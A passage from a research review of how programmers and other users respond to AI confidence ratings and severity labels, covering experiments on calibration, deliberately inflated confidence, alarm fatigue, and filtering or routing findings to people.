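Participants got feedback after every trial, regardless of their answer. A programmer who dismisses a finding usually learns that it was real only if the bug causes trouble, perhaps months later. One who accepts an unnecessary but harmless fix may never learn that the finding was false. Programmers also don't investigate every finding, and if they check only the high-confidence ones, they get no evidence about whether the low ratings are too low. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none.

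Participants in the dot task also had no way to check the AI's answer. They could only judge it right or wrong, whereas a programmer can also trace the code or run a test, which might take two minutes or a whole afternoon. Much of the value of a confidence rating is that it helps the programmer decide whether checking is worth the time, and the experiment didn't test whether people learn to make this decision well.

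The AI's confidence was also far more informative than a real reviewer's is likely to be. Someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged whether its answer was right 97% of the time, which implies an AUROC above 0.99. When models graded student answers, the AUROC of the larger models' stated confidence was only 0.61 to 0.64. People need to see many more outcomes to learn what such weak ratings mean. If a reviewer's findings rated 90% are real only 70% of the time, a programmer who checks ten of them will typically find that seven are real. But a perfectly calibrated reviewer would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, so ten outcomes are only weak evidence of overconfidence.

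Two earlier experiments suggest that people's responses to an AI's confidence depend heavily on feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify which of three US cities a photo showed. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without ever finding out which answers were right.

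Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. People in this group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people with the calibrated AI. The overconfident AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated AI. The underconfident AI's advice raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, because people rejected more of its correct advice.

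In the second experiment, another 126 people were divided into the same three groups, but the researchers told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. Participants also got feedback during the ten practice photos. This time, 74% of people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they accepted less wrong advice. But they also rejected more correct advice, so their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly larger than in the first experiment. They also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before.

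The warning may have caused some of this overcorrection. Li and colleagues illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one. A team that warns programmers about an overconfident reviewer should therefore state the measured gap or, better, correct the ratings before displaying them.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who had no information about a model's performance judged it by whether it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This is a reasonable test for a programmer who knows the code well, but an automated reviewer that shares the programmer's misconceptions will also agree with them and gain unwarranted trust.

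### What skilled people do

Two trivia tournaments provide the clearest contrast to these online tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

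When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the answer was hardly better than chance. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the AIs, so nobody had ensured that 90% confidence meant the same thing for each. A team running several automated reviewers side by side would have the same problem.

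The skilled players failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases. They made the mistake that most worries designers, giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI one, in only 1.7%. When the players' first answer was wrong but one of the AIs supported it, the rate of missed correct answers rose to 64.5%.

On other questions, an AI could answer without asking its human teammates, who could mute it for the rest of the game. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it, which fits Rechkemmer and Yin's finding about observed accuracy. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal.

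The tournaments suggest that experts still need good ratings, though expertise may shift the main risk from accepting bad advice towards rejecting good advice. This evidence comes from only 23 trivia players, and programmers may respond differently.

### Does calibrating a model change people's decisions?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, studied this question in two experiments with online workers. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the model's estimate of whether the borrower would repay it and could change their rating. Each person did 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each one.

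Calibrating the model changed neither how much people said they trusted it nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions. But the original model was already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, and calibration lowered both to below 0.01. Few people would act differently because a forecast said 72% instead of 80%. Language models' stated confidence is often much further off, as the tests of instruction tuning showed, so correcting it would change the displayed numbers far more. The experiments therefore don't show that calibration is useless for a badly overconfident reviewer.

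Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky decisions. According to this theory, people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The correction displays a more extreme number so that the person perceives the intended one:

displayed probability = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^k, with k = 1.41

With this formula, an 80% chance appears as 94% and a 10% chance as about 5%. In both experiments, applying this correction to the calibrated model made people's decisions follow its predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did. Reported trust still didn't change, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

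People followed the predictions more closely, but this does not show that they made better decisions. The rain task had no right answer, because one person may risk a picnic that another would cancel. Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether the correction improved loan decisions. The corrected numbers are also deliberately wrong if people take them literally.

### The case for overstating confidence

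Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, adjusted an AI's confidence to make people's final answers as accurate as possible. Online participants answered two-choice questions about a painting's period, the city in a photo, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated.

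In a first round, people changed their response only about half the time after seeing advice. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would change it and by how much. They then used the network's simulated people to fit a formula for the displayed confidence:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × L + β))

Here L is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling, but the researchers fitted it to people's behaviour instead of to the AI's accuracy. If α and β are both 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and no recommendation appears with less than 73% confidence. The fitted formula also had a large β, so even doubtful advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

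New participants in the United States generally gave more accurate final answers when they saw the inflated confidence instead of the original. The researchers then tried the same formula in the United Kingdom, with 50 participants for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The combined improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

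Overstatement probably helped because people gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgement. Whether it helps depends on who is usually right when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is right with probability a, the person with probability h, and their errors are independent, then among cases where exactly one of them is right, the AI's share is:

a × (1 − h) / (a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a))

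The table applies this to three tasks. Real errors are not independent, so the shares are only rough. For the first two tasks, the accuracy figures for people working alone come from the earlier US participants.

| Task | People alone | AI advice | AI's share when exactly one is right | Effect of overstated confidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% | +8.5 points (UK) |
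| Cities, Vodrahalli and colleagues | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% | +1.7 points (UK) |
| Cities, Li and colleagues | 65.1% | 70% | 56% | −4.7 points |

Overstatement helped when the AI was much better than the people and hurt when it was only slightly better. This pattern fits the formula, but the experiments also inflated confidence in different ways, so the table doesn't prove that the accuracy gap caused the different results. In code review, the programmer often knows the code better than the reviewer. If a programmer judges 80% of findings correctly and the reviewer's findings are right 60% of the time, the formula gives the reviewer a share of only 27%, and pushing the programmer to agree would do harm.

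The positive result also came from people who got no feedback on individual questions and had little time to adapt. In the dot experiment, people who got feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. If programmers do the same, inflated ratings will lose their effect, and the vendor will have to inflate them further to get the same response. The city-photo experiments suggest that programmers who learn about the inflation from someone else may start to doubt the findings as well as the ratings.

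Another objection is that the method is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. Besides causing occasional wrong answers, it can keep users from weighing the chance of a mistake against its consequences. Only the programmer may know that a mistaken change to the payment system would waste a week of work, while one to an internal script would do no harm. If the tool displays an honest 70% for both findings, the programmer can check the first and accept the second. If the vendor displays 90% for both because this raises average accuracy, the programmer may skip a check that was worth making.

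Li and colleagues warn that this kind of manipulation is especially risky when someone has an interest in the user's choice. Vendors of automated reviewers have such an interest, because a higher addressing rate makes their product look better. A vendor could raise that rate by inflating the confidence its reviewer shows, even if many of the resulting changes were unnecessary.

Telling participants the AI's true accuracy might have achieved some of the same benefit without misleading them. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, although it was 90.1% accurate for paintings and 87.5% for cities. The inflated confidence may therefore have partly made up for the understated accuracy. Since stated accuracy affected whether people followed the model in the speed-dating experiment, a fair test would compare inflated confidence with honest confidence accompanied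 by the correct accuracy figure for each task.

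## How do severity labels change what reviewers look at and fix?

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of severity labels by showing programmers the same finding, labelled "High" for some and "Low" for others. The closest experiment put priority labels on bug fixes instead of findings. Another gave developers an automated review without varying any labels, which shows how flagged lines affect where developers look. Field studies record what developers fix, but they can't easily separate the effect of the label from that of the bug. Research on alarms and medical alerts suggests how too many serious labels could backfire, though that work is very different from code review.

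### The same fix with a high or low priority

In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues had 37 students, mostly postgraduates, review six bug fixes for a Java charting library while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each fix came with a bug report that gave its priority as high or low and its author as senior or junior. The researchers varied these labels but kept the code the same.

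The students spent an average of 449 seconds on a high-priority fix and 406 on a low-priority one, a difference of 11%. They also rated the overall quality of high-priority fixes higher. They looked more at the tests when a fix was labeled high-priority and more at the repaired code when it was labeled low-priority. Yet 68% of them said that urgency did not affect whether they accepted a fix.

They accepted 56% of the high-priority fixes and 50% of the low-priority ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. Even if all 222 reviews were independent, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the label could have had no effect on decisions or quite a large one.

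The effects on time and perceived quality are also tentative. The researchers tested many outcomes, so one or two could have reached significance by chance. A passage in the methods section also seems to describe a different experiment, about GitHub Copilot. The task differs from reading an automated review as well. A high priority on a fix means that the bug matters, and the student still has to judge whether the fix works. A "High" on a finding could also persuade a programmer that the bug exists.

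### Developers with and without an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an automated review changes what people find. They planted 48 problems, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, across Java and Python versions of six small programs. Twenty-nine developers with professional experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

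In the first condition, the developer started without a review. In the second, the developer received a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others. In the third, the developer received a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was automated. It represented a much better automated reviewer than any that existed at the time.

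| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review provided (mean) | None provided | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
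| Developer's confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average. They wrote longer reviews than developers who worked alone but found no more of the planted problems. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the additional ones that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the additional ones from GPT-4. The automated review therefore led people to report more minor problems without helping them find more of the serious ones. For example, GPT-4 missed a serious problem in a number converter, which used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16. The severity ratings are rough because the two raters agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance agreement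 and 1 is perfect agreement).

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the automated review had flagged. The line counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two developers who keep the same eight comments will cover many of the same lines even if each also searched the whole program. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three conditions.

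The planted problems are better evidence. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average. If developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%, but the median was 50%. Some of the shortfall may be because the problems GPT-4 missed were also harder for people. Developers still looked for problems themselves, since their final reviews contained an average of about five that were not in the automated review.

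A current model would probably find far more than 42% of these planted problems, so the experiment is out of date as a test of automated reviewers. The way people treat such a list may have changed less, but the participants had little time to learn how far to trust the tool, the programs had at most 528 lines, and each condition had only 24 reviews.

Severity labels could strengthen this pull on attention, because many tools list the most severe findings first. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people reviewed a change to several files and were more likely to find the bugs in whichever files came first. A finding rated less severe than it is could therefore get less attention simply because it appears lower in the list.

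### What developers act on

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured how often review comments were addressed in public GitHub projects. They studied 4,486 comments from four automated reviewers in 51 repositories, and 1,166 comments by people in the same repositories over the same periods. Language models classified each comment by whether later edits had addressed it. On a sample of 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models identified the addressed ones with 91.5% accuracy.

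Developers addressed 60% of the human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the automated ones, depending on the tool. The automated reviewers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer products may do much better. Greptile reports 61% for late 2026, though it may count differently.

Sun and colleagues examined 36 factors that might predict whether developers address a comment, but not severity. Several of the strongest predictors relate more to how easy a comment is to act on than to how severe the problem is. Among specific, actionable automated comments, developers addressed 23.2% of those that consisted mostly of code and 4.2% of those with no code. Developers with at most 124 earlier commits to the project addressed about 16%, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced group. These differences could partly reflect which tools each project used, but they suggest that developers might address a critical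 design flaw with no simple fix less often than a trivial error with a ready-made correction.

Developers also leave correct findings alone on purpose. *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study at Amazon, examines what developers write in reply to CodeGuru, the company's static analyser. In one conversation, CodeGuru warned that a timestamp did not record its time zone. The developers agreed, but left the code unchanged because their system always ran on the same time zone. An addressing rate counts this warning the same way as a false alarm.

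Replies to an analyser's comments provide information that ratings would not, because developers rarely rate the comments. Earlier studies that Cirisci and colleagues cite found that developers rated fewer than 5% of them, while more than 15% of CodeGuru's comments get at least one reply.

### Does static-analysis severity predict fixes?

Static analysers have attached priorities to warnings for decades, so researchers can check whether developers fix the high-priority ones more often. In *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, Kim and Ernst (2007) ran three analysers on three Java programs and followed the warnings through later versions. Bug fixes removed 6%, 9% and 9% of all warnings in the three programs, and at most 3%, 12% and 8% of those the tools had marked as high priority. Using the tools' priorities to predict which warnings would matter would have worked about as well as picking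 at random.

Most of the other warnings stayed in the code. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) reports that over 90% either remained or disappeared in changes that were not bug fixes. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (Yedida, Kang and colleagues, 2022) says that developers act on few warnings because so many are false alarms. But *Pre-trained Model-based Actionable Warning Identification* (2024) notes that an unfixed warning may also be real but unimportant to the people using the tool.

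The cloud-security study showed that the same rule can match both a harmless setting and a dangerous one, so a fixed severity for each rule is a weak guide. *Sorald* (2021), which describes a tool that fixes warnings automatically, cites researchers who argue that developers can't tell a warning's actual impact from SonarQube's severity level alone. It also cites evidence that developers prefer warnings they know how to fix. A language model that reads the surrounding code could in principle assign more useful severities, but these studies didn't test one.

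### Why a higher fix rate doesn't prove that the label worked

Developers who ignore severity labels can still fix a larger share of findings labelled High than of those labelled Low, so a difference in fix rates doesn't by itself show that the labels persuade people. Suppose developers judge severity for themselves and fix 70% of serious bugs and 10% of minor ones. If 80 of every 100 High findings are serious, they will fix 56 of those and 2 of the 20 minor ones, for a fix rate of 58%. If 20 of every 100 Low findings are serious, they will fix 14 of those and 8 of the 80 minor ones, for a fix rate of 22%.

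Developers do seem to respond to how serious a bug actually is. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) sorts 297 bugs from open-source projects into three classes by how much harm they could cause. Maintainers had backported the fix, or copied it into older releases still in use, for 8.3% of the least harmful bugs, 20.6% of the middle class and 41.9% of the most harmful. They made these decisions before the paper's classes existed, so the classes can't have influenced them. Some of the difference may be because some projects backport more than others.

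*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), a study of code review at Meta, reports a similar pattern. Security comments made up only 2.0% of a sample of comments from the company's automated reviewer, but 20.1% of the comments that developers had responded to positively and acted on. Developers were apparently picking out the security comments, though they may have had labels to help them, and the two samples were collected differently.

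A severity label that is too low can also lead people to neglect a serious bug. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) reports that vulnerabilities whose severity is underestimated in the first report get a lower priority afterwards. This is closer to evidence that the label itself affects priority, because the label and the true severity differ. But a poorly written report could cause both the low rating and the low priority.

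Maddila and colleagues also compared developers who saw a rating with developers who didn't. The rating measured "drift", how far an AI agent's code departed from what the developer had asked for, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than severity. Developers who saw the score reduced drift between two versions of the same change by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. However, they had chosen to use a new interface and may have been more careful to begin with. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in a second test that made fewer assumptions.

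A vendor could easily settle whether severity labels affect which findings get fixed by hiding the label on a random half of them. Without an experiment, a researcher could compare fix rates on either side of a boundary between CVSS bands. A flaw that scores 6.9 is Medium and one that scores 7.0 is High, although the two are about equally serious. If the fix rate jumped at 7.0, the likely cause would be the label or a deadline that companies attach to it. The test would fail if assessors raised scores to 7.0 or above for flaws they wanted fixed.

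Yabesi and colleagues cite earlier studies of GitHub patches, which found that projects accepted high-priority patches more often. But when Yabesi and colleagues varied the label and held the code constant, they found no significant difference.

### False alarms and graded warnings

Outside software, psychologists have directly studied how people respond to unreliable warnings. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. If they couldn't tell which alarms were true, they would have missed about three quarters of the true ones.

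Frequent false warnings don't always lead people to ignore true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings did not ignore more of the true ones. One plausible reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft on their screens and could judge each warning for themselves. Programmers who know the code may be able to do the same, unlike those who have just joined the project.

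A graded warning gives people a basis for choosing which alarms to answer. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while a second system signalled, by colour or in spoken words, how likely it was that something needed their attention. The graded warnings could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their workload. The grades expressed likelihood, so they were closer to confidence ratings than to severity ratings. Confidence ratings address the problem of false alarms more directly than severity ratings do.

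The best-known evidence on severity grades comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors who order two drugs that interact badly. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two academic medical centres. Both used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently by severity and prevented doctors from overriding the most severe ones.

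| | Tiered alerts | Untiered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Doctors complied, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Doctors complied, most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Doctors complied, moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% shows only that the block worked. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and compliance was almost three times as high at the hospital with tiers. But Paterno and colleagues compared only two hospitals, which could also have differed in staff, patients, ordering software and local habits. Having tens of thousands of alerts doesn't rule out those differences. Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily mean that patients benefited, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to override an alert.

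Even without tiers, doctors complied with 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderately severe ones. They could evidently recognise many of the dangerous combinations, much as the maintainers recognised harmful bugs.

### What happens when most findings are "High"?

Suppose a reviewer reports 100 real bugs, of which 10 are severe, and a programmer has time to investigate 12. If the reviewer labels 12 findings High and 9 of them are severe, the programmer can investigate all 12 and get to 9 of the 10 severe bugs. If it labels 60 High, including all 10 severe ones, and the programmer picks 12 of these at random, only 2 will be severe on average. Picking 12 of the 100 at random without any labels would give an average of 1.2. Labeling so many findings High makes the labels almost useless for deciding where to start, even though every severe bug is labeled correctly.

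The severity inflation described earlier makes this second pattern a realistic risk. Programmers would presumably learn that "High" usually means something minor and respond to it less, as people do with unreliable alarms. This is an extrapolation, because the alarm experiments used false alarms, whereas an overrated finding is still a real bug. Programmers might mind false alarms more, since investigating one reveals no bug.

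Developers' reports are consistent with this worry. In mid-2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed another 24 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 42% said that automated reviewers left nitpicking comments at least half the time, and 45% said that code authors failed to engage with automated comments that often. One interviewee thought that colleagues would ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been so noisy. If that reaction is typical, developers may keep ignoring severity labels for some time after a team corrects inflated ones.

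The same survey suggests that more people are starting to depend on these labels. About 25% of respondents used AI to decide which changes in a pull request to focus on, and 15% used it to rank review comments. Interviewees said this ranking was often based on priority or severity. An inflated rating could then affect which code people read as well as which findings they fix.

### Does a list without severe findings reassure too much?

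Severity labels describe only the problems that the reviewer found. A programmer who sees three minor findings and nothing above "Low" might conclude that the change is safe, even if the reviewer rated all three correctly but missed a bug that deletes customer data.

In the experiment with 29 developers, GPT-4's review of a Python stopwatch program reported no problems, although the researchers had planted four. They did not report separate results for the developers who received that review, so we can't tell whether the clean result made them search less. Overall, developers added few of the planted problems that GPT-4 had missed, which gives some reason for concern.

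How much a lack of flags should reassure people depends on how often the automated reviewer misses problems. Meta's Spotlight, which Maddila and colleagues describe, marks the parts of a change that most need a person's attention and ranks them by severity. They tested it on 298 changes, 208 of which contained a problem that a human reviewer had raised. Spotlight flagged nothing in 42% of those 208 changes. The published averages imply that it also flagged nothing in about 62% of the changes without a known problem.

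A result with no flags is therefore only slightly more common for good changes than for bad ones. If 20% of a team's changes contain a problem like these, the chance of a problem when Spotlight flags nothing is:

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.62) = 0.14

An empty list should lower a programmer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to about 14%, which hardly justifies skipping the review. If the reviewer missed only 5% of problems and its false alarm rate stayed the same, an empty list would lower the estimate to 2%.

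At Meta, an author can merge some changes before a colleague reviews them if the drift score is low and Spotlight flags nothing. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes so far, but developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Changes that pass two automated checks should be safer than average, so the higher rate is a mild warning sign of false reassurance. It isn't proof, because both rates are very low and developers revert changes for many reasons.

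In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said that automated comments missed important issues at least half the time. This worry might make developers check the code, or they might merge the change anyway. An experiment could test this by giving developers the same code with a serious bug, along with an empty list of findings, a list of minor findings or no automated review, and counting how many in each group find the bug.

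## Should ratings be shown to reviewers or used to filter and route findings?

A tool can use its ratings without displaying them. It can filter findings by hiding those that score too low, or route them by using the rating to decide whether a machine or a person settles each case. The best experiments on routing come from fact-checking and question answering. The main evidence on filtering in code review is what companies report about their own systems.

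### When is a finding worth showing?

A programmer spends time checking a finding whether or not it is real, but gains something only if it is. Showing it is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the finding is real, L is the loss that catching the defect would prevent (minus the cost of the fix), and c is the cost of checking. Dividing by L gives the minimum probability, c / L. If a check takes 10 minutes, the minimum depends on the loss like this:

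| Loss prevented | Minimum probability |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 17% |
| 8 hours | 2.1% |
| 40 hours | 0.4% |

A single confidence cut-off for all findings therefore works badly. A cut-off of 50% would hide a finding that has a 30% chance of being real and would save 40 hours if it is, giving up 12 hours of expected savings to avoid a 10-minute check. It would also show a finding that has a 60% chance of being real and would save 15 minutes if it is, even though checking it takes 10 minutes and saves only 9 on average.

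Suppose a review tool assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 minor findings, but only 50 are real. Checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and catching a real one saves 15. At 90% confidence, each check would save 13.5 minutes on average, so the tool shows them all. The programmers then spend 1,000 minutes checking and save 750, a net loss of about four hours. If catching a real defect saved 40 hours instead, the overstatement wouldn't matter, because checking would be worthwhile at any confidence above about 0.4%. Rescaling the confidence is therefore most useful for minor findings.

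Inflated severity does similar damage. If the model rates a 15-minute defect as a 40-hour one, the minimum probability for showing it falls from 67% to 0.4%. The tool might then show a finding with a 5% chance of being real, which takes 10 minutes to check and saves 45 seconds on average. Underrating is less common but can waste much more time. If the model rates a 40-hour defect as a 15-minute one and gives it a 50% chance of being real, the filter hides it and loses 20 hours of expected savings.

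The rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer. If programmers recognise only 80% of the real defects they check, the minimum rises from 67% to 83% for a 15-minute defect and from 0.4% to 0.5% for a 40-hour one. The 0.4% minimum is also unrealistic, because it means checking about 240 findings to catch one defect, and people respond less to warnings that are usually false. Stated confidence can't identify findings with such a low chance of being real either, since models rarely use the bottom of the scale. For potentially severe findings, gathering better evidence, such as by trying to reproduce the bug, makes more sense than setting a very low cut-off.

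A filter also has to estimate L, but it lacks the programmer's knowledge of how much harm a failure would do. This is the main argument for showing ratings to reviewers instead, but it holds only if reviewers use the ratings well.

### Routing in a fact-checking experiment

It makes sense to route a case to a person if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right and the improvement is worth the person's time. The AI's confidence alone isn't enough to decide this, because a case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for a person.

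Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They calculated the judge's confidence as the share of remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, rather than asking the judge to state it.

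The researchers also recruited 475 people online to judge the sentences without AI help. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the recruits' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
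| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences after seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

Routing worked because people were better than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences. They got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI, a net gain of about 30 sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences, so a person would rarely have improved on it.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results for, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone. Cost is a bigger obstacle for code review, since few teams would run a reviewer 50 times on every change.

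### Showing the verdict or only the evidence

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the low-confidence sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% figure isn't stated in the paper but follows from its published averages.

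| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with selected quotes were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they also led many people to accept its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who also saw its confidence were still significantly less accurate than unaided people, whether they saw it with only the verdict or with all the other help.

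All 280 sentences had a confidence of 62% or less, so people who saw the rating could tell that the AI was unsure, but they still followed its wrong verdicts. This doesn't prove that the rating itself did harm, because the overreliance tests compared each display only with no help, and the harm from showing the verdict alone narrowly missed statistical significance.

Other changes didn't help much either. Showing two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts caused no overreliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people. Paying people a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts. Every kind of help also slowed people down, which raises c in the threshold rule.

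The researchers got the 91.3% figure by collecting more judgements from people who saw search results and quotes. Some of these people had gained practice in the earlier experiments. Individually, they averaged 75.1% on the 280 sentences. In a later round, practised people without help averaged 74.1%, which suggests that much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice.

In that later round, the search results and quotes no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing the full output, including confidence, lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. But routing still helped. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when practised, unaided people judged the low-confidence sentences.

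### The follow-up on other tasks

Rishub Jain also led a follow-up in May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions on general knowledge, facts, long documents and spotting deception, with answers from over 420 people recruited online. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. This time the researchers used the model's stated confidence, rescaled on a separate set of questions. They left out one set of questions that the model almost always got right and tested routing on 952 others.

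The AI got 68.9% of the questions right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. The best routing methods reached 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. Three of these came from a set of factual questions that people could look up, the task most like the DeepMind experiment. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so it can't rule out that routing had no effect.

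Routing could have improved accuracy only to about 78%, even if it were perfect, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence also didn't show which questions people would get right and it would get wrong. Its confidence was somewhat informative overall, with a Brier score of 0.174, better than the 0.214 it would have scored by stating 69% every time. But low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the AI got 19.3% right and people got 12.5%, so handing those questions to people would have made the results worse. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

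Xu and colleagues also looked at the questions in each set with the lowest AI confidence and used 122 of them for testing. On these, people working alone averaged 28.4%, compared with 37.7% for the AI. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their average rose to 38.3%.

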